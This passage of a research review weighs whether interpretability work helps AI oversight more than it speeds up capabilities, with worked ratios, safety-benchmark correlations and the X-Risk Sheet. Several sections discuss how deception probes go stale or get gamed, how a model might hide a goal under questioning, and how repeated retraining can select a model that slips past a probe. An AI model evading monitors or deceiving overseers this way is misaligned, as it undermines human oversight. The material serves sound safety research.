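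To address that problem, McGrath proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. The training tools have to run on every example, so they must use little compute, and sparse autoencoders might be suitable. A test before release happens only once, so auditors could use slower methods, such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate for a long time. He acknowledges that many tools rely on the same assumptions about how models represent information, so a change that affects one may affect the others. He has more confidence in activation oracles and other flexible tools that rely on fewer assumptions. He calls all such solutions hypothetical and says that they, like the plan to use interpretability as a test set, need extensive testing before anyone uses them on a frontier model.

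The July 2026 review similarly argues that developers may train on any measure of good behavior, including an internal one, as long as they keep others that are unrelated to it. This argument depends on the measures being truly unrelated, and two detectors with different designs can still share blind spots. The review's author, who works on this question at the research group Aether, recommends caution until people have measured how often different detectors fail together.

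Even a probe that developers keep out of training can go out of date when the model changes. In one experiment covered by the review, general-purpose deception probes became much less accurate after reinforcement learning that involved no probe, though a new probe could still detect the misbehavior. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), from November, reports a milder version of the problem. Its researchers trained a probe to tell whether a problem could be solved from the information given, where a positive score meant that it could. They then trained the model with ordinary reinforcement learning and left the probe unchanged.

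In the ten worst runs from one starting model, the probe still ranked solvable problems above unsolvable ones, with an AUROC of 92% to 99%. But its scores had shifted. Solvable problems averaged between +22 and +27, and unsolvable ones, which should have been negative, averaged between +2 and +13. An overseer who kept the original threshold of zero would have classified most unsolvable problems as solvable. Setting a new threshold would fix this, but it requires fresh examples with known answers. These are easy to produce for puzzles but much harder to find when an overseer wants to know whether a model is hiding its intentions.

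## Can understanding for oversight be separated from understanding for capability?

Goodfire expects the same intentional design methods to make models safer and help them learn faster. Some safety researchers think this overlap is unavoidable, because anyone who understands a model well enough to make it safe will also see how to make it more capable. Others argue that interpretability has had almost no effect on capabilities, and that researchers can check this by measuring the effect. The evidence so far supports a position between the two. Knowledge gained for one purpose often helps with the other, but how much it helps varies enormously between findings.

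### Whether the benefits grow together

In 2023 the safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued that interpretability's potential to advance capabilities is probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment, because better tools give better insights and developers can use those insights for either purpose. If so, the field's small effect on capabilities up to then was not very reassuring, since interpretability may have been too far behind the best models to be useful for anything.

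Lucius Bushnaq, who works on interpretability, holds a stronger version of this view. He thinks that aligning AI and detecting deception require far deeper understanding than anyone has today. His rough standard is that people should know enough to write a program about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training a model. He also sees little sign that current architectures are close to the best that existing hardware and data allow, because developers found them mostly by guesswork. People who met his standard would therefore probably know how to build much better models. A commenter who shared this view compared interpretability to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide into one branch for bombs and another for reactors. The commenter doubted that anyone could tell in advance which insights would mainly help alignment.

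Supporters of interpretability often accept that understanding leads to improvement. Potts writes that "deep causal theories always lead to transformative new hypotheses, techniques, and products", and counts this in the field's favor. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (McKernon and Shovelain, 2023) treats the same premise as a danger. Its example is DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which found a better way to balance a model's size against the available computing power and produced a model that outperformed its competitors. But DeepMind found this by training many models and comparing the results, without examining what was inside them. The example shows that general knowledge about models can be valuable, but not that interpretability provides it.

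Even if the benefits do grow in proportion, that doesn't tell us whether interpretability does more good than harm. Suppose it makes adequate oversight available *S* days sooner, but also brings powerful AI forward by *C* days. Overseers gain *S* − *C* days. If *C* is proportional to *S*, so that *C* = *kS*, their gain is

*S* − *C* = (1 − *k*)*S*

Each improvement in interpretability helps overseers if *k* is 0.1 and leaves them worse off if *k* is 2. Proportionality means only that *k* stays the same as the tools improve, and the argument gives no reason to think that *k* is above 1.

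In 2023, one safety researcher tried to estimate this ratio for safety research in general. Multiplying several rough guesses put the side effects at 1% to 10% of the benefits, and further corrections lowered the estimate to about 1%. The estimate is rough, but anyone who thinks the side effects outweigh the benefits has to explain why it is too low by a factor of a hundred.

The value of *k* probably also differs between findings. Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that there is no general answer. For example, they thought that a sparse coding scheme for separating the concepts that share a model's neurons would be less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight into how Transformers store those concepts. Similarly, McKernon and Shovelain consider it much safer to work out a model's values than its plans, because developers could use what they learn about its plans to improve its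 planning.

Recent results show how large these differences can be. The probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues separated false denials from honest ones when the text gave no way to tell them apart, but this result did not show how to build a stronger model. Developers have used learned attention sinks in released models, but the sinks have done little for oversight. These differences arise partly because recognizing something usually takes less knowledge than building it. Researchers can train a probe on a signal without knowing how the model computes it.

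Bushnaq could reply that probes aren't the kind of understanding he means. The probe that missed a model's lies to free users shows how unreliable shallow tools can be. If overseers will eventually need something much deeper, the present differences between findings may not last. His argument is about tools that nobody has built, so today's results can't refute it, but they show that some useful oversight is possible without the understanding he describes.

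### What the track record shows

In a 2023 online exchange, one participant challenged the others to name a single substantial advance in the best models that transparency research had decisively influenced. The participant thought the field had produced almost no side effects on capabilities, and that the entanglement people worried about was only conceptual. In practice, researchers can measure a model's general performance and a safety measure, such as how well people detect trojans (hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers), and see which of them an intervention changes.

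The same participant gave the example of adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to inputs designed to fool it. Methods that improved robustness tended to lower accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, so they were clearly separable from general capability. If robustness research ever became the best way to raise ImageNet scores, capability researchers would take it up and safety researchers should move to something else. On this account, whether a topic is separable depends on the current state of the field.

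Another participant replied that useful insight into models usually has side effects. Companies hold back many products because AI is unreliable, so research that makes models more robust or honest also makes them more valuable. This seemed especially likely for research that reveals what models are doing internally. The first participant answered that commercial value is different from general capability. A safer model may sell better and attract investment without being more intelligent, and this speeds up progress much less than direct work on capabilities does.

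People who disagree on this question are partly talking about different things. A test of general capability would not detect indirect effects, such as a company earning money from a more trustworthy model and spending it on training the next one. But if every such effect counted against a method, hardly any successful safety research would be acceptable, since customers want safe products too.

The original challenge was reasonable in 2023, when H3 and Hyena were the usual counterexamples. Developers now use learned attention sinks in released models, so the effect on capabilities, though still small, is no longer quite "almost none".

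The public record is also incomplete. Companies have good reason to keep their most useful findings private. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers." If an interpretability finding had improved training at such a company, outsiders might never hear of it. Some influence also leaves no record. Interpretability articles are common reading in machine learning courses and may give engineers better intuitions that they never trace back to a source.

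Interpretability's record of doing little to advance capabilities is reassuring only if future tools resemble past ones. The record would be the same if Hobbhahn and Chan are right that interpretability was too weak to help anyone much. We can test their explanation by seeing what happens as the tools improve. So far, probes have become good enough for companies to use in monitoring without a comparable effect on capabilities, which is some evidence against the view that the benefits to oversight and capabilities grow in strict proportion.

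### Few interpretability researchers, many capability researchers

Interpretability research can be worth doing even if it also advances capabilities. Far more people work on making models capable than on understanding them, so overseers may learn a lot from a new finding and developers very little, even if it's useful to both.

An invented example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose that oversight researchers produce 200 useful findings a year and capability researchers produce 10,000, and that a typical interpretability finding counts as one finding for oversight and half a finding for capability. It then advances oversight by 1/200 of a year, or 1.8 days, and capability by 0.5/10,000 of a year, or 26 minutes. In the notation above, *k* is 0.01.

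One participant in the 2023 exchange made a similar estimate for the whole field. If a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored their side effects completely, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Even adding 10% more people to work directly on capabilities would speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and computing power is limited.

The argument also applies to recruitment. An academic at the University of Melbourne pointed out that colleagues who took up interpretability would otherwise be publishing capability research. They would probably choose interpretability topics that also help capabilities, but this could still be better than their previous work.

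The weak point is that a large field, besides diluting a new finding, contains more people who can use it, with more money and computing power than oversight researchers have. Several people in the 2023 discussions thought that capability gains are easier to achieve than understanding, so developers would get more out of a shared insight than overseers would. In the example, a typical finding would then count as more than half a finding for capability, but it would have to count as 50 findings for the two effects to be equal.

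McKernon and Shovelain use the imbalance in numbers to support the opposite advice. They suspect that commercial researchers greatly outnumber safety researchers, so safety researchers could leave interpretability with little effect on the field, and they might do more good working on other topics. This is a fair challenge to the invented example, which assumes that nobody else would have made the finding. If a company would have made it a month later anyway, both the benefit and the harm are smaller, and the main concern becomes what else the researcher could have done with the time.

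### When one finding outweighs the rest

The calculation also assumes that all findings matter about equally. Hobbhahn and Chan expect a few publishing decisions to account for most of the impact, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

Suppose a research program produces 100 findings. Ninety-nine are typical, and the table shows how the total changes with the last one.

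| The last finding | Oversight arrives sooner by | Powerful AI arrives sooner by | Net change for overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 183 days | 2 days | +181 days |
| Advances capability by 120 days | 183 days | 122 days | +61 days |
| Advances capability by 365 days | 183 days | 367 days | −184 days |
| Advances both by 365 days | 546 days | 367 days | +179 days |

In the third row, the program does more harm than good even though 99 of its 100 findings were well worth having, and someone who had seen only those first 99 would have had no warning. In the last row, the same breakthrough in capability does no net harm because it helps oversight just as much. Proportionality is the reassuring assumption here, though it is usually given as a reason to worry about interpretability, because the danger comes from a rare finding that helps capability far more than oversight.

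Nobody knows how likely such a finding is. No known gain from interpretability comes close to bringing powerful AI forward by several months. But the history of AI includes single ideas with very large effects. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made the initial training of AI models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed important innovations from small models to see how much each contributed, and could account for less than a tenfold gain.

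Part of the explanation is that some innovations matter much more in large models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses their results for the change from the LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, to the Transformer. With about 10¹⁵ operations of training compute, the change had the same effect as using 6 times the compute. With 10¹⁷ operations, the effect was equivalent to 28 times the compute, and extrapolating to the scale of the first Transformers gives about 91 times.

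The Transformer did not come from interpretability, so this shows only that such ideas exist. Still, a researcher who tries to predict side effects by testing a new component on a small model may greatly underestimate its effect in a large one. The researcher could also overestimate it, as with H3.

### A faster route that people understand better

Interpretability research that speeds up capabilities might still be worth doing if it changes the kind of AI that developers build. Hubinger reported in 2019 that this was part of Olah's hope, and the discussion that followed set out the reasoning more fully. Some routes to powerful AI are faster and some are easier to align, and interpretability research opens up routes of the second kind. If developers will take the fastest route whatever the risk, it is better for the fastest route to be one that is easier to understand, even if they reach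 powerful AI sooner.

One contributor to the 2023 debate would rather have AI capabilities arrive six months early in a world where everyone can easily look inside their models, and does so to improve them, than six months later in a world without those tools. The contributor argued that interpretability tools, like cars or software libraries, improve through thousands of small changes by their users, some of whom will use the tools to build stronger models.

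The main objection is that people don't necessarily understand a system just because they understand its parts. An engineer can describe exactly what a gate in an attention layer computes without knowing what a model with 2.8 trillion parameters has learned to use its gates for. Overseers mostly need to know what training has put into the weights, rather than how the architecture works. The architectures in the earlier examples came partly from studying trained models, yet the models built with them are almost as hard to interpret as their predecessors. Intentional design fits the argument better because it tries to control what a model learns, but it has hardly been tested.

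Another objection is that understanding may always be one generation behind. A commenter in 2019 imagined a field in which theorists explain why current models work and experimenters use those explanations to narrow their search for better models. The experimenters still rely on much trial and error, so the theorists' success leads to a stronger model that nobody understands yet. Another researcher later described this as capability research using up the slack that interpretability creates. Whether overseers end up ahead depends on whether their tools carry over to the new model. Retraining a probe is quick, but working out a circuit in detail can take months.

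One defender of the argument thought that such objections were too clever. In most branches of engineering, people who understand what they are building are more likely to get what they want, and concluding that understanding makes things worse takes a more complicated story. If partial understanding really is more dangerous than none, the only hope is to reach full understanding in one step or to work in secret until then. The defender admitted that the argument is much weaker if AI capabilities jump suddenly, because developers would then have little time to apply what they had learned.

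Another participant in 2019 expected interpretability to help safety well before it sped up capabilities, because the existing methods of building models were so hard to beat. Their best example of a capability gain was a study of why image generators left checkerboard patterns in their pictures, and that study mainly helped the models do what people intended. The participant would have been more cautious if interpretability had already seemed to be speeding up capabilities. By that standard, the gains since 2023 justify somewhat more caution, but not abandoning the work.

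### Algorithmic progress and automated research

Most of these arguments date from 2019 to 2023. At that time, people did nearly all AI research and many observers expected progress to come mainly from more computing power, but both conditions have since changed.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. He was discussing how companies might pace AI development, not the side effects of interpretability, but his claim bears on them. If progress depends more on ideas than on hardware, an interpretability finding that leads to a better algorithm does more to bring powerful AI closer than it would if hardware mattered more.

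This probably makes little difference for typical findings. The 2023 estimate that side effects cancel about 1% of the benefit assumed that capability research accounted for less than 30% of what brings powerful AI closer, with the rest coming from factors such as better hardware and experience with products. Raising that share to 100% would raise the loss to only about 3%. Rare large findings are more worrying, because a company can apply a better algorithm to the chips it already has.

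Kaplan was replying to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that could connect oversight and capability more directly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggests that companies track how well their models predict text after the first stage of training. They would agree on common limits based on this and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they had reached some milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

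Under such an agreement, better interpretability would itself speed up capabilities by letting companies cross the next limit sooner. This need not reduce safety if the milestone really measures oversight. The danger is that companies could meet the milestone with a tool that misses deception. Readable but false descriptions of activations would then do more harm than they do now, because companies would rely on them when deciding to build stronger models.

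A limit of this kind would also leave out some capability gains that interpretability might bring. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki's measure covers only the first stage of training. By that measure, OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, and Mowshowitz concludes that almost all of their progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages. Rewarding a model through probes happens in those later stages, so any capability it added would not count towards the limit.

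AI systems now also do a growing share of AI research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic concludes that monitoring AI will matter much more if AI systems build their own successors, but this leaves open whether interpretability would also help them do so faster.

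McKernon and Shovelain argued in 2023 that making models interpretable to people is much safer than making them interpretable to AI, because a system that understands its own workings can improve itself more easily. By then, GPT-4 had already written explanations of individual neurons in GPT-2. The distinction is becoming harder to maintain because AI agents now use interpretability tools to audit other models, since people are too slow to examine everything themselves. An agent that can search a model's activations for signs of deception could also search them for wasted computation.

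Automated research could increase the side effects by putting findings to use faster. In 2023, years might pass before an engineer noticed that a published insight suggested a better architecture. A company with thousands of research agents could have them test every new interpretability paper for possible improvements, and would be much less likely to overlook the rare important paper.

But the same agents could also make interpretability less necessary for capability. If agents can compare thousands of variants of a component, much as Alibaba's researchers compared gates, developers may get most of the available improvements without understanding any of them. Overseers, however, can't simply try many explanations and keep the one that scores best when a model might be hiding something.

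Nobody has measured which of these effects is larger, but automated research weakens the argument from the number of researchers, because a company can assign a thousand more agents to either field in an afternoon. How much one more finding adds to oversight or to capability will then depend less on how many people enter each field and more on how companies divide their computing power between the two.

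## Criteria and measurements for judging the balance

A company that divides its computing power between oversight and capability needs a way to tell which one a piece of research helps. Researchers can measure part of the answer on existing models. The rest depends on how others later use the finding, and researchers have only rough criteria for judging that.

### Comparing a safety gain with the trend

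Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring how much a method improves a safety goal, such as resistance to attacks. They also recommend measuring how it affects general capability, using something like accuracy on a standard image test or rewards in Atari games. Stronger models often do better on safety tests without any help from safety researchers, so a method improves the balance only if it raises the safety score by more than the extra capability alone would have.

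One example is anomaly detection, which means detecting inputs unlike those a model was trained on. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at this, so ordinary classifiers form a rising trend on a graph of the two scores. A method that only adds capability moves a classifier along that trend. A method improves the balance if it raises the classifier's anomaly detection score above what the trend predicts for its accuracy.

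Hendrycks and Mazeika describe this comparison in words and graphs. In notation that is not theirs, it is

*D* = Δ*S* − *b*Δ*C*

Here Δ*S* is the change in the safety score and Δ*C* is the change in the capability score. The slope *b* is the number of safety points a typical model gains per point of capability. The result, *D*, is the differential gain, in points on the safety test.

Suppose existing models gain half a point on an honesty test for every point they gain on a general exam, so *b* is 0.5. The table compares three invented methods.

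| Method | Change in honesty | Change in exam score | Differential gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering towards honesty | +10 | +2 | +9 |
| Longer training | +10 | +20 | 0 |
| Cautious fine-tuning | +3 | −4 | +5 |

Steering and longer training improve honesty equally, but longer training makes the model only as honest as one would expect from a more capable model. Cautious fine-tuning has the smallest effect on honesty, yet it leaves the model five points more honest than is typical for its capability.

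A method can have a large differential gain and still add a lot of capability. A method that raised honesty by 30 points and the exam score by 20 would score +20, more than any method in the table. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore suggest that more cautious researchers also check that capability hardly changes.

The result can also mislead when stronger models do worse on a safety test. If *b* were −0.5, a method that added 20 points on the exam and nothing to honesty would score +10, because a typical model with the same exam gain would have lost 10 points of honesty. Preventing that loss has some value, but the model is more capable and no more honest than before. Researchers should report all three numbers.

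### The X-Risk Sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, for researchers to complete about their own papers ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Six of its 15 items concern the balance between safety and capability:

- **Item 9:** How does the work improve safety more than general capability? The simplest answer is evidence that it improves safety with no appreciable side effect on capability.
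- **Item 10:** How might the work speed up capabilities or bring existential risks closer? This makes researchers look for weaknesses in their own case.
- **Item 11:** Does the work make progress on tasks that capability researchers usually study?
- **Item 12:** Does it improve, or help research on, general goals such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning or planning?
- **Item 13:** Does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict how well people do at the task? If so, the task may also depend on general intelligence in AI.
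- **Item 14:** Does the work advance safety along with other capabilities, or as a result of advancing them? Hendrycks and Mazeika think safety researchers have enough to do without this.

The last four are boxes to tick, and a tick counts against the work without settling the matter.

Hendrycks and Mazeika include completed sheets for several papers. One is for adversarial training, which makes an image classifier more robust by training it on images altered to fool it. The method lowers accuracy on ordinary images and requires more computation for training, so it clearly improves the balance. Another is for Jiminy Cricket, a set of text games that test whether AI agents behave morally. For their experiments, its developers modified a popular software library to generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently. They disclosed this under item 10 but left item 12 unticked because other tools already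 offered similar speedups.

The sheet's main weakness is that researchers judge their own work. Taken literally, item 12 also covers almost any discovery about how language models work, since nearly all such discoveries could help someone's research on prediction or reasoning. Researchers have to decide how remote a benefit must be before they can ignore it, and they have a stake in the answer.

### The sheet for representation engineering

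*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) includes a completed sheet for an interpretability method. Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote the paper, so the team probably understood the sheet's questions. The method finds directions in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as truthfulness, then uses them to read the model's internal state or steer the model.

Under item 9, Zou and colleagues answer that "the underlying model is fixed and has its behavior nudged", so the work doesn't broadly improve general capabilities. They leave item 14 unticked. The only danger they give under item 10 is that people may worry less about deceptive AI and so race harder to build AI.

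Their own results cast doubt on this. In one experiment, they gave Llama-2 models a few sample questions from each of five ordinary question-answering tests. They then compared the models' usual accuracy with the accuracy of choosing whichever answer scored highest along the truthfulness direction. The table shows averages for models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

| Test | Usual accuracy | Accuracy using the direction |
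|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA | 48.4% | 59.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 67.9% | 68.7% |
| ARC (easy) | 84.6% | 86.4% |
| ARC (challenge) | 59.9% | 65.7% |
| RACE | 49.5% | 60.3% |

Reading the direction raised accuracy by six percentage points on average. The model itself was fixed, but it did better on ordinary tasks with the reading method than without it. But the largest model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 78.5% to 75.1%, and a few random choices of sample questions gave much worse results.

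The steering results cast more doubt on the sheet's answer. Zou and colleagues tested steering on TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. Their best method raised the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 35.9% to 54.0%, but more than tripled the computation needed to answer. Another method, LoRRA, reached 47.5% with almost no extra computation. LoRRA trains a small set of additional weights that developers can merge into the model, so the model is no longer fixed. As LoRRA trained the model to be honest, the model's accuracy on ordinary question-answering tests also rose. This gain is a capabilities externality, which is a reason to tick item 14.

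Zou and colleagues could reply that the scores rise because the model stops contradicting its own beliefs. They attribute much of the poor performance on TruthfulQA to this kind of dishonesty, because the internal direction often identifies the right answer when the model gives a wrong one.

This may be part of the explanation, but the tests can't confirm it because TruthfulQA and the ordinary tests mark answers right or wrong without checking what the model believes. If a model misses a question about a reading passage and the direction gives the right answer, the model may have been lying or made poor use of information it had, and developers gain accuracy in both cases.

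The same paper has better evidence of an improved balance. Zou and colleagues used LoRRA to make models behave less immorally and seek less power in the text games of the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter model's power score fell from 106.2 to 100.0 and its immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5, while its average reward barely changed (from 19.5 to 19.4). This result comes much closer than a higher TruthfulQA score to showing what the sheet is meant to establish.

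The share of the TruthfulQA gain that the formula attributes to safety depends on which models are used to estimate the slope. With the usual scoring, the three Llama-2 models got 31.0%, 35.9% and 29.9%, in order of size. Among these three, larger models are no more truthful, so the whole gain would count as differential. But a study of many more models the following year found a strong trend.

### How closely safety benchmarks track capability

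Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. Their title refers to presenting capability gains as progress on safety. They began by giving each model a single capability score. For 26 chat models, they collected results on 12 capability benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If *z*ᵢⱼ is the rescaled result of model *i* on benchmark *j*, the model's capability score is

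*c*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *z*ᵢⱼ

The weights *w*ⱼ come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. The resulting score explained 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. They call any correlation below 40% low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

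The table gives some of their results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would prefer | 78.7% |
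| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behavior in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they studied closely tracked capability, so a company could improve its results on these just by training a larger model. TruthfulQA is one of these benchmarks, so a higher score there is weak evidence that representation engineering made models safer in a way that extra capability would not have.

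Even two measures of the same property can give very different results. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5% with language models' accuracy on MMLU, while root mean squared calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score combines calibration error with a second quantity that shrinks as a model becomes very accurate, so across models the score largely measures accuracy. Ren and colleagues conclude that arguing about whether a research area "is" safety is a poor substitute for measuring these correlations.

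They did not test any measure of interpretability. They left out transparency, along with some other areas, because it had no well-established benchmarks. Their results therefore don't show whether progress in interpretability tracks general capability.

A correlation also doesn't show how much a safety score would improve from greater capability alone. Suppose that five models score 50.1, 50.2, 50.3, 50.4 and 50.5 on a safety test, in order of capability. The correlation is 100%, but the slope is tiny, so a method that raises the score to 60 has clearly done something that extra capability would not. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a co-author's post about the paper, similarly argues that targeted safety work may produce disproportionately large improvements despite a high correlation if scores barely vary among models of very different capability.

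### What later studies found

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed *The MASK Benchmark* with this problem in mind, to try to separate honesty from accuracy. They put a model under pressure to say something false, then ask it about the same fact under neutral conditions to find out what it believes. The model counts as lying if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, whether or not the belief is correct. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Methods based on representation engineering partly improved honesty on this benchmark. This result supports the claim in the 2023 sheet better than TruthfulQA does, because a model can't raise its honesty score on MASK just by knowing more facts.

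*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined AI agents are to behave dangerously, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between its safety scores and a popular ranking of chatbots. This suggests that the benchmark measures something other than general quality, but it doesn't show that the benchmark measures safety well, because random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a bad measure. In the benchmark R-Judge, models read records of what AI agents did and decide whether each one is unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores better on the benchmark's main measure than five of the 21 models tested, all of which can tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

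Wang and colleagues also found that the correlation with capability can change a lot as researchers add models. One R-Judge measure is the share of harmless records that a model recognizes as harmless. Its correlation with MMLU was 0.85 across their first nine models and 0.16 across 20. A researcher who had stopped at nine would have concluded that the measure mostly tracked capability. Another measure on the same records also gives credit for recognizing unsafe ones, and its correlation across the 20 models was 0.71. Any estimate of the slope in the formula can also change as models are added, especially when it comes from only a few.

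The choice of safety test matters too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those labelled with the same capability tend to rank models in a similar order, while those labelled with the same safety concept do not. A safety concept may cover several things, so this isn't necessarily a flaw, but a method could improve the balance on one honesty test and worsen it on another.

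### What before-and-after tests miss

All these measurements compare different models, or one model before and after a change. An interpretability tool that only reads a model doesn't change its safety or capability scores, so the differential gain is zero however useful the tool is.

Researchers can measure safety gains by how well overseers do instead of how the model behaves. For example, in the auditing games of Sheshadri and colleagues, tools that used model internals raised the auditor's success rate by 6.7 percentage points on the easiest models, without changing the models. Researchers should compare that gain with how much better a more capable auditor would do without the tool.

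Measurements of capability effects have no such fix. Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads without making any model stronger, so a before-and-after test would have found no effect on capability. But in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues name the discovery as a direct influence on Mamba. That influence may have been modest, and it appeared only later, in models that other people built.

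To measure such an effect, researchers would have to compare later models with the ones developers would have built without the finding. A company could now try something similar by giving a finding to one group of AI agents, withholding it from another and comparing the models the two groups design. This would work only for unpublished findings, because agents may have learned published ones in training. It would also miss findings that become useful only after several further ideas.

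### Who can use a finding, and on which models

Where measurement fails, researchers have to judge a finding by its likely uses. The most obvious criterion is whether people would use it to oversee models or to make them perform better. Orgad and colleagues advise researchers to identify their audience and the decisions they want to inform. Auditors and policymakers, for example, need summaries of a whole system, while developers need to know which training data to remove or which behaviors to strengthen. A summary for auditors is less likely than a guide to training data to make a model more capable.

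The criterion fails when one finding serves both oversight and capabilities. Goodfire's analysis of Olmo 3's training data could help an overseer block a dangerous training run or help a developer keep more of the capability gains. The overseer and the developer often work for the same company. Orgad and colleagues count both better safety and better performance as successes, so their advice helps researchers make their work useful but doesn't help them decide whether it benefits safety or performance more.

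A related criterion is whether a finding applies to one model or to many. In an online discussion, one developer of an interpretability tool expected any capability gains to come mostly from specific findings, such as that a particular model is biased on some topic and needs more varied training data. That kind of finding helps the rest of the field far less than a way to improve every Transformer.

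A finding about one model may come from a method that works on many. The truthfulness direction in a Llama-2 model is useless in a different model, but the procedure of Zou and colleagues typically needs only 5 to 128 examples to find a new one. Generality also helps oversight. Orgad and colleagues want findings that hold across architectures and sizes, since auditors can't start from scratch with every model. Choosing only findings that don't generalize would limit the side effects on capabilities, but partly by making the research less useful for oversight.

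Another test is whether the result could directly help a capability researcher. Neel Nanda suggested this test in 2023, excluding help that comes through a better understanding of models. He thought indirect effects were too difficult to trace and that trying to trace them would paralyze researchers.

The test can miss ways that others will use a finding to advance capabilities, as the research on induction heads shows. The 2022 paper explained an ability that Transformers already had and didn't propose a better model, so a researcher applying the test that year would probably have seen little to worry about. Within months, the H3 team turned the explanation into a design goal. By the time Nanda proposed his test, he could cite induction heads as an example of the effects that concerned him, but researchers have to judge their work before they know what others will do with it.

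### Whether simpler methods do as well

The important comparison for a tool meant to improve oversight is with a black-box baseline. Orgad and colleagues criticize interpretability researchers for "grading on a curve", or comparing their methods only with one another. They want comparisons with ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, which often beat interpretability methods at steering on the AxBench benchmark. If a simpler method works as well, the interpretability tool adds little to oversight, and even a small side effect on capability could outweigh its benefit.

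This criterion can lead overseers to reject a tool they will need later. In the tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, questioning models with hidden goals worked as well as using a probe. A future model might learn to hide its goal when questioned, while its activations still revealed it. Questioning would then fail, and overseers who had dropped the probe because of the earlier tie would have no alternative. A tie on today's models is a reason to keep testing a tool, preferably on models that have learned to defeat the simpler method.

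The equivalent question about capability is whether developers could get the same gain more easily in some other way. Hendrycks and Mazeika use this reasoning in their sheet for Jiminy Cricket, where they note that other software already provided similar speedups. In their sheet for an anomaly detection method, they likewise argue that better detectors might help models choose which examples to learn from, but that developers have other ways to get such benefits.

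This can go wrong because a component that adds little itself can still be a step towards one that adds more. H3, for example, contributed to the design of Mamba, which developers now use in large models. But someone judging H3 by its results in the hybrid models, where an older component did nearly as well, would have concluded that it added almost nothing to what developers already had.

### Performance costs and held-out checks

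The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper suggested in 2023 that researchers consider whether a method makes models perform worse. He observed that many techniques for making models more interpretable do this, including adversarial training and designs that divide a model into separate modules or force its information through a bottleneck. He thought publishing such work might be especially important, since capability researchers have little reason to use a method that weakens their models. He noted exceptions, such as tools for editing what a model knows.

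A method that lowers a model's performance may still advance capabilities, because the loss may not carry over to other kinds of model. Adversarial training makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary images, but Hendrycks and Mazeika note that other researchers have used it to improve language models. The loss may also prevent the safety benefit, since a method that developers won't adopt does little for safety or capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that most people who use image classifiers avoid adversarial training because it reduces accuracy, is slower and is harder to implement.

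The last criterion is whether overseers still have a held-out check after developers use the method. This follows from Amodei's proposal to treat interpretability as a test set. By this criterion, two uses of the same probe can deserve opposite verdicts even if they have the same immediate effect on the model's honesty and capability.

A probe can lose its independence even if it is kept out of the reward. Suppose a company audits a model with a probe, finds signs of deception, changes the training data and tries again. If the 20th model is the first to pass and the company releases it, the company has selected a model for its low score on the probe. The model may be honest, or the probe may have missed its deception. No single training run used the probe, so an outside auditor would have to know about the 19 failed attempts to judge how much the pass proves.

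## How the main research agendas compare

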